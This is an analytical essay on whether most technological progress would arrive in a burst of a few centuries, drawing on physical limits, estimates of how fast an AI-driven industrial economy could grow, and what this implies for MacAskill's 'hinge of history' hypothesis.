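The economist Martin Weitzman gave one version of this argument in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, as when Edison's lamp combined electricity with a carbon filament. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Each successful pair becomes a new idea that inventors can combine with all the others, so the number of possibilities eventually grows faster than any exponential. If inventors can combine any number of ideas at once, 300 ideas allow about 10^90 combinations, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy and too many for a civilization ever to try. Weitzman concluded that the work of turning possible ideas into usable ones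 is what limits growth.

If so, the number of inventions depends mainly on how much work people do. This counts against the front-loading argument, since almost all work happens after the burst. But some economists doubt that combinations explain much. Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, criticizes a related theory, the "adjacent possible", and stresses the role of breakthrough inventors and innovative entrepreneurs. If the important advances are breakthroughs of this kind, counting combinations is a poor way to estimate how many are left.

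Mathematics is a more rigorous example of something that no civilization could finish. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and could be listed by a machine, then some true statements about numbers can't be proved from it. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the enlarged system will also leave some truths unprovable.

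But mathematics can be endless even if its practical uses are limited. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 how much information a noisy radio channel can carry without errors. For decades engineers were far from that limit. In 2001 a team designed codes that, in theory, needed only about 0.1 per cent more signal power than the minimum. Mathematicians can keep discovering new codes forever, but none can reduce the required power much further.

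The physicist David Deutsch makes the broadest case, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, provided they have the right knowledge, and that knowledge can grow without bound. In his view, every good explanation raises new problems, so we will always be near the beginning. His first claim supports premise 3, because it implies that nothing permanently prevents people from reaching the physical limits. His second claim threatens the conclusion, because if technology includes understanding, no century could supply most of it.

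Any finite region can store only a finite amount of information, so knowledge there can't grow literally without end, but the limit is so high that it hardly matters. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would hold about 10^31 bits, so the number of its possible states has about 3 × 10^30 digits. A civilization would run out of time long before it had been through them all. A better reply to Deutsch is that unbounded growth may still be very slow. His argument implies that there is always something more to learn, but leaves open whether the next discovery will be as useful as the last.

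Physicists might also discover that today's limits are wrong. In 1890 an engineer would have said that a kilogram of good fuel could release about 30 million joules, the energy in coal. Less than fifty years later, physicists discovered that a kilogram of uranium releases more than two million times as much when its atoms split. But new physics can also rule out possibilities. The same engineer would have known of no maximum speed, until Einstein's theory of relativity set one in 1905. Relativity also limits the energy in a kilogram of anything to about a thousand times what uranium releases, so another two-millionfold jump seems very unlikely.

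Some open questions in physics may require enormous experiments. The Large Hadron Collider is a ring 27 kilometres around. Physicists expect gravity and quantum theory to merge at energies about 10^15 times higher than its collisions reach. With the same magnets, a ring for such energies would be about 2,500 light years around, nearly a million times the length of Neptune's orbit. Better accelerators could be much smaller, but perhaps not small enough to fit in the solar system. In that case, discoveries in this area could not come until long after the burst.

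It is unclear whether such discoveries would improve any machine. Effects that appear only at extreme energies have almost no influence on ordinary matter, or physicists would already have noticed them in ordinary experiments. A civilization would probably have to create similarly extreme energies to use them. Still, the possibility that such discoveries would improve machines is the most serious way premise 3 could be wrong about performance, and nobody can put a sensible probability on it.

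### Designs and performance

Most of the arguments for endless progress concern the number of possible designs, while the limits in the table concern how well a design can perform. Suppose every new design for a pump has an efficiency chosen at random between 0 and 100 per cent. On average, the best of 9 designs will be 90 per cent efficient, the best of 99 will be 99 per cent efficient, and the best of 999 will be 99.9 per cent efficient. Engineers could keep producing new designs for a billion years, but after the first thousand, the gains in efficiency would be too small for almost anyone to notice.

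The strong claim is about improvement, so "technology" has to mean performance. If it meant the number of different designs, the claim would almost certainly be false, because nearly all designs would come after the burst, just as nearly all discoveries would in a simple count.

Measuring performance requires a purpose, though, and people keep inventing new purposes. A list of limits drawn up in 1700 would have included lamps and ships but not telephones, and would have missed most of what engineers have improved since. Defenders of premise 3 can answer that all these purposes depend on a few basic abilities, such as moving things, processing information and arranging atoms. Once those are close to their limits, a new purpose would need new designs but not much new capability. This answer seems reasonable for machines, but it is less convincing where success depends on people's tastes or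 on knowledge of one particular thing, such as a disease.

### Weather, drugs and games

Weather forecasting shows how enormous effort can improve a field very little. In the interview, Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times larger might extend short-term forecasts by a week or so. Because weather is chaotic, any error in measuring today's conditions grows until the forecast is useless, and each halving of that error extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

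Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes. Halving the width of each box in all three dimensions, along with the length of each time step, takes about 16 times as much computing, so a trillionfold increase allows about ten halvings. If these extended useful forecasts by a week, each would add about 17 hours. Measured in days, progress would then match premise 1, with equal steps for equal multiples of effort. But small disturbances grow faster than large ones, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could set an absolute limit on forecasts, however good the measurements. Researchers often put the limit at about two weeks. On that view, today's useful forecasts of about ten days are already most of the way to the limit, and a vast civilization would gain more from building things that can withstand any weather than from improving its forecasts.

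Drug design has far more possibilities. Chemists often estimate that about 10^60 molecules are of a size and type that could work as medicines. If a computer could assess each one using one joule, the Sun's entire output over 5 billion years would be enough to assess about one molecule in every 10^16. So the search could continue for as long as the Sun lasts.

Treatment of any one disease has a much closer limit, because no drug can do better than curing every patient without side effects. Current drugs for hepatitis C already cure more than 95 per cent of patients, so patients would gain almost nothing if chemists found a million other molecules that worked equally well. Bacteria, however, evolve resistance, so researchers may have to keep finding new antibiotics just to maintain the same cure rate. Ageing is harder to classify. Preventing it altogether would be a limit of a sort, but people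 might then want better memories or stronger bodies, and nobody knows how far those could be improved.

Performance in games such as chess has a limit. With perfect play, every position is either a win for one side or a draw, so there is a best possible player, even if no computer ever works out all the moves. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts always leads to a draw, so a program that never loses can improve only by winning more often when opponents make mistakes. Shulman says that in go and chess there is still room for improvement beyond the best humans. When programs do reach the limit in existing games, people can keep inventing new ones.

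Art has no such limit, because there is no agreed scale on which a song could be perfect. Listeners still want new music, though few think music has improved since Bach the way computers have since 1950. If each new song counts as progress, nearly all progress in music will come long after the burst. But most of it may already have happened if progress means better sound reproduction, since digital recordings cover the full range of pitches people can hear.

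## Whether a few centuries would be enough time

Premise 4 is that the expansion to the scale of the solar system takes centuries, not millennia. The Sun's whole output is about 1.9 × 10^13 times present energy use, so energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach it. The time this takes depends on the rate of growth:

| Growth per year | Time per doubling | Time to the Sun's full output | Time to a thousandth of it |
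|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1,550 years | 1,200 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 890 years | 690 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 320 years | 250 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 44 years | 34 years |

World energy demand has grown by about 2.4 per cent a year over the past 75 years. At that rate, it would take nearly 1,300 years to match the Sun's full output. Matching it in three centuries would require growth of about 10.7 per cent a year. Reaching even a thousandth of the Sun's output in that time, which would be enough for the burst to supply half of the orders of magnitude, would require about 8 per cent. Both rates are above the world economy's growth of about 6 per cent in 1965. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for three decades, but largely by adopting technology that other countries already had.

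A civilization growing this fast would get the benefits while it was still growing, without needing another century at full output. If research rises in proportion to energy, 320 years of growth at 10 per cent would add about 2 × 10^14 present-day years of research. This is 12.6 orders of magnitude more than the assumed past stock of 50 years, and a further century at the Sun's full output would add only about one more order of magnitude. Losses from working in parallel would reduce these gains, as before.

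### Machines that build machines

The human population has never grown by much more than 2 per cent a year, so an economy that grows by 10 per cent a year for centuries needs non-human workers. Writers who think such growth is feasible expect artificial intelligence to do the mental work and robots the physical work. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines can build more machines.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argues that twice as many workers produce at least twice as much, once they have enough buildings and equipment. Adding computers has not had this effect so far because they can do only a small part of the work in the economy. Historically, it has taken about five doublings of the world's computing power to double the computer industry's revenue. Shulman expects each doubling to at least double revenue if computers become able to replace people in nearly every task.

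The most detailed estimate of how fast such an economy could grow comes from Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each of 398 industries buys from every other. If nobody consumes anything, then for each good

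output = amount used up in making other goods + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × stock needed as equipment

where *g* is the growth rate. Binder looked for the mix of industries that allows the largest *g*. He assumed that machines do all the work but that technology does not otherwise improve.

He put the cost of a robot at $30,000. A robot working around the clock at $30 an hour would produce about $260,000 of value a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. On a middling estimate of the computing power that matches a human brain, one server costing $425,000 with its building and cooling could replace more than a hundred workers. Binder then added other costs one at a time:

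| Cost added | Doubling time with wartime shifts | Doubling time if factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| Delays of one month for equipment and six for buildings | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Consumption by people | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

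Even at 2.2 years per doubling, 44 doublings would take less than a century. But the tables describe factories on Earth, where sunlight allows at most about 13 doublings, and the other 31 would have to happen in space. The present economy also makes too little of what a fast-growing one needs. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17 per cent of output. In the second part of the series, he estimates that the US economy would take several years to change over.

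Full automation is the assumption that matters most. Binder says economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he concedes that they may be right.

The energy supply could become the slowest part of the economy to copy. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so an economy that ran on them could not double much faster than that. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double within weeks if robot labour were abundant. Its panels are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, built to last one year instead of 25. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once Binder includes the factories and the transport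 of materials, it would double in between ten days and a month. This estimate covers only the energy supply, and robots and computer chips might take longer to copy because they have longer supply chains. The design also relies on types of solar cell and battery that nobody yet makes at scale.

### Dismantling a planet

For the doublings that have to happen in space, Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long it would take to surround the Sun with solar collectors made from the planet Mercury. They assumed that:

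- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that collectors receive becomes useful energy;
- a tenth of that energy launches material into space, and the rest goes on processing it or is lost;
- turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years;
- half of the planet's mass is suitable.

New collectors send energy back to Mercury to power the launch of more material. On these assumptions, the machines would take the whole planet apart in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

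Their figures imply that a collector takes about three days to generate the energy needed to launch and process its material. The project's speed therefore depends mainly on the five-year delay. If the delay were fifty years, a rough calculation with the same figures suggests the whole project would take between two and three centuries, which would still just about fit the claim.

The essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* criticizes the plan for the heat it would produce, and this problem looks serious. Lifting all of Mercury's mass against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If the work also released that much energy as heat at the planet, and the machines couldn't survive a surface hotter than about 700°C, Mercury would need more than 13,000 years to radiate the heat away.

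A lighter design would avoid most of this delay. Armstrong and Sandberg describe collectors that average half a millimetre of iron, but say the reflecting film could be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, with struts to support it. Film that thin would use only a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and the planet could radiate the heat from launching it in a little over 20 years. If the struts and machinery made the collectors ten times heavier, it would take a little over 200 years. The published figure of 31 years is probably too short for dismantling the whole planet, but collecting most of the Sun's light within a few centuries still looks physically possible.

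The 31 years also start only once the machines exist. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will develop self-copying machines and artificial intelligence "over the next few millennia", which is much too late for the strong claim. A self-copying machine can also be slow. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a 500-tonne self-copying probe that would take 500 years to make each copy, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. At that speed, 44 doublings would take 22,000 years.

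### Who would do the research

A larger industry supports more research only if there are people or machines to do it. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, argues that the supply of potential innovators is running out. Birth rates are falling, and education in rich countries can't keep expanding as it did in the twentieth century. Researchers are also getting older, and they need longer training and larger teams to reach the edge of what is known. Kenny expects technology to keep advancing, but considerably more slowly.

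If people have to do all the research, this is a strong objection to premise 4. The usual reply is that AI systems could do it instead. That reply requires AI to eventually become good enough to replace human researchers, and it is stronger if AI speeds up its own development.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modeled this feedback. AI systems help researchers find more efficient algorithms, and better algorithms make the next AI systems more capable. The authors call the process a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without any additional people or computer chips. In the notation used earlier, this happens if

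φ + (effect of AI capability on discovery) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

where each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in its cause. AI can therefore push the total above 1 even when φ alone is well below it.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, those seven points would have to roughly triple research productivity, a gain of about 15 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point, based on AI engineers' reports of how much the systems help them. At that rate, seven points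 would not quite double productivity, so each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one and the acceleration would fade.

The estimate is very rough, and the gain per point has been rising. Engineers report that AI makes them 1.4 to 4 times faster, but the researchers say such numbers are hard to interpret. In a July note for the evaluation organization METR (2026), two of them listed several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but said they could not rule out a long and rapid one.

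Evidence from particular tasks is also mixed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each 1 per cent improvement taking roughly 16 hours of human work. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing, started from a recent record and made only small further improvements.

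Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Checking whether a program runs faster is much easier than checking whether a new alloy will survive thirty years in orbit. Faster progress in software alone would do little for solar collectors.

The front-loading argument, though, requires only that AI and robots eventually become able to do people's work, even if that takes quite a long time and progress never becomes self-sustaining. If the economy and its energy use grew by 2 per cent a year for the next two centuries and then doubled every 2.2 years, energy use would still reach the Sun's full output in under 300 years. Evidence that AI can't sustain its own progress as of 2026 is therefore weak evidence against premise 4. The objection would be much stronger if it turned out that machines could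 never do some essential work.

### Industries that lag

One slow industry can hold back all the others. If every machine needs a chip and chip production grows by 3 per cent a year, the number of machines can't grow much faster for long, however quickly the steelworks expand. Binder's method partly allows for this, because every industry in his tables has to grow at the same rate. But each industry contains many products, and averaging across them can obscure a slow one.

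In the comments on Binder's post, one reader argued that advanced chips could be such a product, because making them requires a very complex supply chain and long waits for equipment, though the shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the physical capital, so the economy could compensate for long waits by building more chip factories at the same time, but he admitted he had not studied the question in detail. Another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, although people would use less of both as prices rose.

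These objections count more against doubling every year than against 10 per cent annual growth. At 10 per cent, chip factories have more than seven years for each doubling, so an industry could grow several times more slowly than Binder's tables allow and still keep up. But over 44 doublings, almost every industry would have to replace its current materials and methods, and nobody can check in advance that all of them will find replacements.

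### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use rose about sixty-fold, the heat would equal 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, or about 2.4 watts per square metre of its surface. That is roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. If energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would reach that level in 43 years.

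Solar panels on the ground add less heat than this, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. All the energy from nuclear power or beamed down from space is added heat. Heat on Earth sets a deadline for moving industry into space, but it would stop the expansion only if industry in space were not ready by then. With growth of 10 per cent a year, people would have several decades to prepare, but if the economy doubled every year, they would have about six years.

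### Experiments and distance

Testing a treatment that might let people live to 150 would take many decades, so researchers could run only a few such trials in a row in three centuries. They could test a thousand versions at once and stop the failures early, but they would still have to wait for one trial to end before using its final results to design the next.

Faster growth would at first leave less time for slow experiments. An economy that reached the Sun's full output in 44 years would have time for only four successive ten-year experiments along the way, compared with 32 if it grew at 10 per cent a year. But it would still have two and a half of the "few centuries" left, and could use them to run slow experiments with enormous resources. The objection is strongest for medicine and for anything whose durability has to be tested. It matters much less for chips or engines, which engineers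 can test in days or months.

Light delay is a similar problem for researchers far apart. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, so a message from one side of the swarm to the other would take almost six and a half minutes. People could easily work with such a delay, since scientists once waited weeks for letters. For a computer that thought a million times as fast as a person, the delay would be equivalent to a person waiting about twelve years. Fast computers would therefore work mostly with others nearby, which would add to the losses from parallel work but would not stop research.

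### Catastrophe

The longer the expansion takes, the more likely it is that something will end it. If the risk of a permanent collapse were one in a thousand each year, a civilization would have a 73 per cent chance of surviving for 320 years. If the risk were one in a hundred, the chance would be 4 per cent over 320 years and 64 per cent over 44 years. Premise 5 already sets this risk aside, so these figures don't affect whether there is enough time for the steps.

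Even a severe temporary disaster need not cause a long delay. A war that destroyed nine-tenths of all industry would set back an economy growing at 10 per cent a year by about 24 years, provided that the survivors kept their knowledge and growth resumed at the same rate.

Danger can also slow growth by making people less willing to invest. Binder uses a standard formula from economics:

growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) / η

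The discount rate is how much less people value each later year, partly because they might not live to see it. Eta (η) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder's figures fit a discount rate of 10 per cent and an η of 1.5. With the same η and wartime shifts, growth would fall to 10 per cent a year only if people discounted the future by about 45 per cent a year. Few people are that pessimistic, although the formula assumes that one sensible planner makes all the decisions.

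### Choosing to go slowly

People might not want an economy that grows this fast. Another reader of Binder's post asked who would be "buying a car every other day", since the people who control the economy will presumably stop expanding it once they have enough. Someone in the thread replied that demand need not come from consumers. Governments could compete in arms races, or groups could try to remake the world to suit their beliefs, and neither has an obvious point where everyone has enough.

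*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Forethought's interview with Binder, discusses why competition makes restraint unstable. Binder gives an example in his series. If two equal countries could each grow by 80 per cent a year, but one consumes half of what it could invest, the other will have twice its production after two years. Gaps also open at lower growth rates, but more slowly. A country with a thousandth of the world economy that grew by 10 per cent a year while the rest grew by 2 per cent would catch up with everyone else combined in about 90 years. A decision to go slowly would therefore have to include almost everyone and last for centuries.

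But competition might not last that long. One country could win, or the leading powers could agree on a limit and enforce it, and after that nobody would have to grow to keep up. Growth of 3 per cent a year under such an agreement would feel fast, but it would take about a thousand years to reach the Sun's full output. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said "very little about its likelihood". This seems right, and it applies to premise 4 as a whole. The physical and economic estimates leave plenty of room for growth above 10 per cent, but we can't infer from them whether people will choose it.

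### How hard the technologies are

Even if energy and research grow fast enough, particular inventions could take longer than expected. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted in an Epoch AI essay, thinks a large population of superhuman AI systems would probably invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch finds it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it can do all AI research. But it argues that the time to build such a spacecraft also depends on how hard the spacecraft is to develop, and that almost nobody has estimated this difficulty for specific future technologies.

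Forecasts of economic growth don't establish how quickly technology would develop, since output can grow without new inventions. Epoch also considers the doubling times of fruit flies and other organisms weak evidence about industry. It proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely, state what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then estimate the time or resources needed. Binder's work on solar power was the only public example it could find.

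One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligent system would invent. Epoch answers that we can start by considering systems that only match the best human experts. If a billion of those could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Engineers have sometimes worked out what was possible long before anyone built it. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch admits that it picked successful cases, and that a list of failed predictions might look much worse.

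Without such estimates, we can know roughly how much research a burst would allow but not which technologies it would produce. Suppose machines that build things atom by atom require a millionfold increase in cumulative research (six orders of magnitude). A civilization whose research grew by 10 per cent a year would have them in about 160 years. If they required an increase of twenty orders of magnitude, it would have to do research using the Sun's full energy output for about 260 million years.

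## What follows for how unusual the present era is

The claim about front-loaded progress bears on whether people who want to improve the very long-term future should spend their money now or invest it for their successors. MacAskill calculates that a fund earning 5 per cent a year after inflation would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years, which is a tiny fraction of a future that lasts billions of years. Spending now makes more sense if the present offers opportunities that later people won't have. If most of the technology that will ever exist arrives within a few centuries, people living in those centuries might settle things that nobody can change afterwards.

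The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that humanity would get through its most dangerous and decisive period if people acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill turned this into a more exact hypothesis, that we are among the very most influential people out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He measures influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. Influence in this sense depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole future but had no way of knowing it would not have been influential.

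### A very low starting probability

MacAskill's main argument against the hypothesis uses Nick Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you should treat yourself, before looking at any evidence, as a random member of all the people who will ever live. If humanity settled a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, with as many people at each as on Earth, there would be a trillion trillion people to come. Your chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in 100 million.

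To raise a probability from one in 100 million to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. For a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, that ratio is about three. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could be millions of times stronger than the evidence from such a trial.

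He also argues that someone who concludes that they live at the most important time ever should suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. People have made this mistake before. Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

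The low starting probability is less of an obstacle than it looks, though. Anyone who expects humanity to fill the galaxy already has to believe that we are among the very first humans, which is just as improbable. MacAskill accepts that living on a single planet makes our time objectively unusual, and that this should considerably raise our estimate of our influence. The remaining dispute is about how closely being early correlates with being influential.

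### Two steps from fast growth

MacAskill considers rapid economic and technological progress the strongest argument for the hypothesis. The argument starts from the calculation that growth cannot continue at anything like today's rate for 10,000 years. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky concludes from the same calculation that we should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse.

MacAskill first argues that if there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. This is far above the starting probability, but the chance for our own century is much smaller. Spread evenly over a hundred centuries, 10 per cent gives each century a chance of one in a thousand.

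The second step gives a reason to expect influence and fast progress to coincide. Certain inventions, such as artificial intelligence or an especially dangerous weapon, might determine how the whole future goes. When technology advances quickly, people make more of the possible inventions each century, so they are more likely to make one of these.

MacAskill concludes only that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years. He also thinks fast change makes it harder to carry out plans that take centuries, because people can't predict what technology their successors will have. That would reduce the influence of anyone trying to help the distant future.

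### What front-loading adds

The second step is weak if a fast period contains only a small part of all technology. In the earlier example, a civilization makes ten advances in one century and then one per century for ten thousand centuries. The fast century is ten times as likely as any other to contain a decisive invention, but its chance is still only about one in a thousand, because nearly all the advances come later. Front-loading removes this weakness by putting a large share of the advances in the fast period.

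To estimate roughly how much difference this makes, suppose that one invention will decide the future and is equally likely to come at any order of magnitude of cumulative research. This assumption resembles Shulman's proposal about irreversible turning points. On the earlier assumptions, a civilization that never uses other stars has about 21 orders of magnitude ahead of it. If research grew by 10 per cent a year from now on, the next hundred years would cover about 3.5 of them, so the decisive invention would have a 16 per cent chance of arriving in that time. If research grew by 2.4 per cent a year, like energy demand in recent decades, the chance would be between 4 and 5 per cent.

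If the invention were equally likely to come in any of the next 5 billion years, the chance of it coming in the next hundred would be one in 50 million. Front-loading with 10 per cent growth raises that chance about eight-millionfold, to about 16 per cent. The increase is close to the factor that MacAskill thought no informal argument could supply, though the comparison is loose because his factor was based on numbers of people and this one on numbers of centuries. The calculation also assumes that the premises are true, but if the whole argument has only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability is still about 1.6 per cent.

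The chance that an invention that settles the future arrives in the next hundred years is 16 per cent if there is only one such invention. That chance falls if more technology remains to be developed, to about 8 per cent if the galaxy and a billion others are available. It rises if several inventions could each settle the future, because the first to arrive might do so before the others are developed. With three such inventions whose timing is independent, the chance that at least one arrives in the next hundred years is 41 per cent.

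However, the same calculation supports MacAskill's reservation about the present. At 10 per cent growth, the second and third centuries from now would each bring slightly more orders of magnitude than the first. Front-loading therefore makes the next few centuries look special, but it does not single out the people alive today.

MacAskill has since become much more willing to believe that our time is special, for different reasons. He told 80,000 Hours that people who reasoned from the details of a situation had made better predictions about the coronavirus, solar power and AI than people who expected broad trends to continue. He also argued that the next five to ten years are unusual because AI is going from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that expert forecasters do not share many of his views. His new position depends on a burst of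 progress, but that burst could contain only a small part of all possible technology.

### Grilo's argument from later welfare

Grilo accepts MacAskill's second step but rejects the link between influence and economic growth. If Grilo's objection from later computation is right, a decisive invention would almost certainly come long after growth has slowed, so he can use the second step against the hypothesis.

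He goes further and argues that we can reject the hypothesis if most welfare will be caused in the long-term future. He expects this because nearly all thinking will happen then, and because better technology will keep reducing the thinking needed per unit of welfare.

The conclusion about welfare hardly depends on when technology improves. If 99.99 per cent of all thinking happens after the burst, nearly all welfare also comes after it, even if thinking becomes no more productive. Supporters of front-loading can agree with Grilo about this.

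Later people could produce most of the welfare without having most of the influence. People who prevented human extinction in 2100 would produce almost none of the welfare of the next billion years, but all of it would depend on what they did. Grilo's argument works only if later welfare does not depend heavily on earlier choices, and under the hinge hypothesis it does. Grilo also argues that advanced AI might make it possible to set a society's course permanently without making that likely. This seems a better objection than the one about welfare, because it applies even if all technology is complete by 2400.

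### If survival is uncertain

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill changed the subject by building a vast future population into his definition. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive it. On MacAskill's version, if we knew we lived at the hinge, we would also know humanity was safe for a very long time, so preventing extinction would not be urgent.

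Mogensen considers replacing the vast population with a vast *expected* population, which allows for early extinction. This changes the starting probability. If *N* is the number of people to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of *N*. Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 1 or a trillion. The average of *N* is about 500 billion, so dividing 1 by it gives about one in 500 billion. But the average of 1/*N* is about a half, because 1/*N* is 1 in the short future.

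If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the starting probability is at least one in 77,000, thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion. If we compared generations instead of individuals, it would be at least 10 per cent, because a last generation is automatically the most influential of all those still to come.

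Premise 5 of the front-loading argument, that nothing stops the expansion, also assumes survival, so the argument fits MacAskill's version of the hypothesis better than Parfit's. To support Parfit's version, it also needs the claim that some of the inventions in the burst could kill everyone. If they could, the burst would bring those dangers close together and make a short future more likely, which on Mogensen's formula raises the probability that we are unusually influential.

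The disagreement over definitions continues. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions from the literature, proposed one of their own, and found that none fully met their three criteria: a central role for human action, relevance to decisions, and implications for how to use resources. They argue that people can justify strong action against a particular danger without first deciding whether the present is the most critical time ever. For example, a government that wants to prevent engineered pandemics doesn't need to know how much technology will be left to develop in a million years.

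### After the burst

In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman argued that an economy that doubled in four months, then in two, then in one, would soon run into physical limits. Change would then become slow and eventually "relatively glacial".

Other kinds of change could continue after technological development ended. Fashions can change without new technology, because people adopt a style while it is rare and abandon it once it is common. A society might go on changing its clothes, music and manners for as long as it lasted.

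But Shulman thinks a society that can fall into an irreversible state will eventually do so, unless it changes how it works. He gives the example of a democracy in which one election in fifty produces a dictator, who then programs AI police to enforce the regime for ever. Such a democracy would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty elections and about one chance in 24,000 of surviving 500. If it held elections every four years, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in 360 million per election to have an even chance of lasting a billion years.

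If computers think quickly, events that would happen eventually could happen very soon. Suppose a society of AI systems thought a million times as fast as people and had a catastrophic war once in every thousand years of its own experience. The war would come within nine hours by human clocks.

The word "eventually" rests on the assumption that the risk stays above some minimum. If the chance of an irreversible disaster were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in each century after that, the total risk over all time would be less than 2 per cent. Shulman allows for something like this when he says that a society could change its rules so that it can no longer fall into a permanent dictatorship. That decision would itself have extremely long-lasting effects, and people might make it during the burst or long afterwards.

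### When invention and influence come apart

People could develop most of the remaining technology within a century without fixing the long-term future. Better batteries and cheaper steel, for example, change how people live but don't stop anyone from choosing differently later. An invention gives its own generation unusual influence only if people use it in a way that others can't undo. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* suggests that early actions could have such effects if humanity's values become locked in, or if society has several possible long-term equilibria and early choices determine which one it reaches.

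MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very fast progress to bring many hard-to-reverse decisions, including ones about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to claim resources in space. Forethought, which published the paper, proposes spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no small group can gain permanent power. If that worked, the same inventions would arrive just as quickly, but fewer of their effects would be permanent.

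The decisive choices could also come long after the inventions. Suppose all technology is complete by 2400, and each year after that there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody uses it to take permanent control. The society would more likely than not last another 690,000 years, and the people who eventually lost or saved it would have far more influence than the inventors' generation. MacAskill points out that people may stay within the solar system for a very long time, where light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour. One group could therefore reach and influence everyone else long after the burst of invention was over.

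Speed can also reduce people's control over events. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill imagines the technological progress of the past hundred years happening in ten, while people think and hold meetings at their usual pace. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last a little over a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who helped manage it, said that with so little time they would probably have made riskier, more aggressive decisions. A period like that could decide the future without being influential in MacAskill's sense, if nobody had time to work out what to do.

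Shulman sees one advantage in the compression. People usually neglect dangers that are fifty or a hundred years away, but if those dangers might arrive within a year, people have a selfish reason to agree on treaties and institutions to prevent them. He would still give up a year or two of progress to have it better managed.

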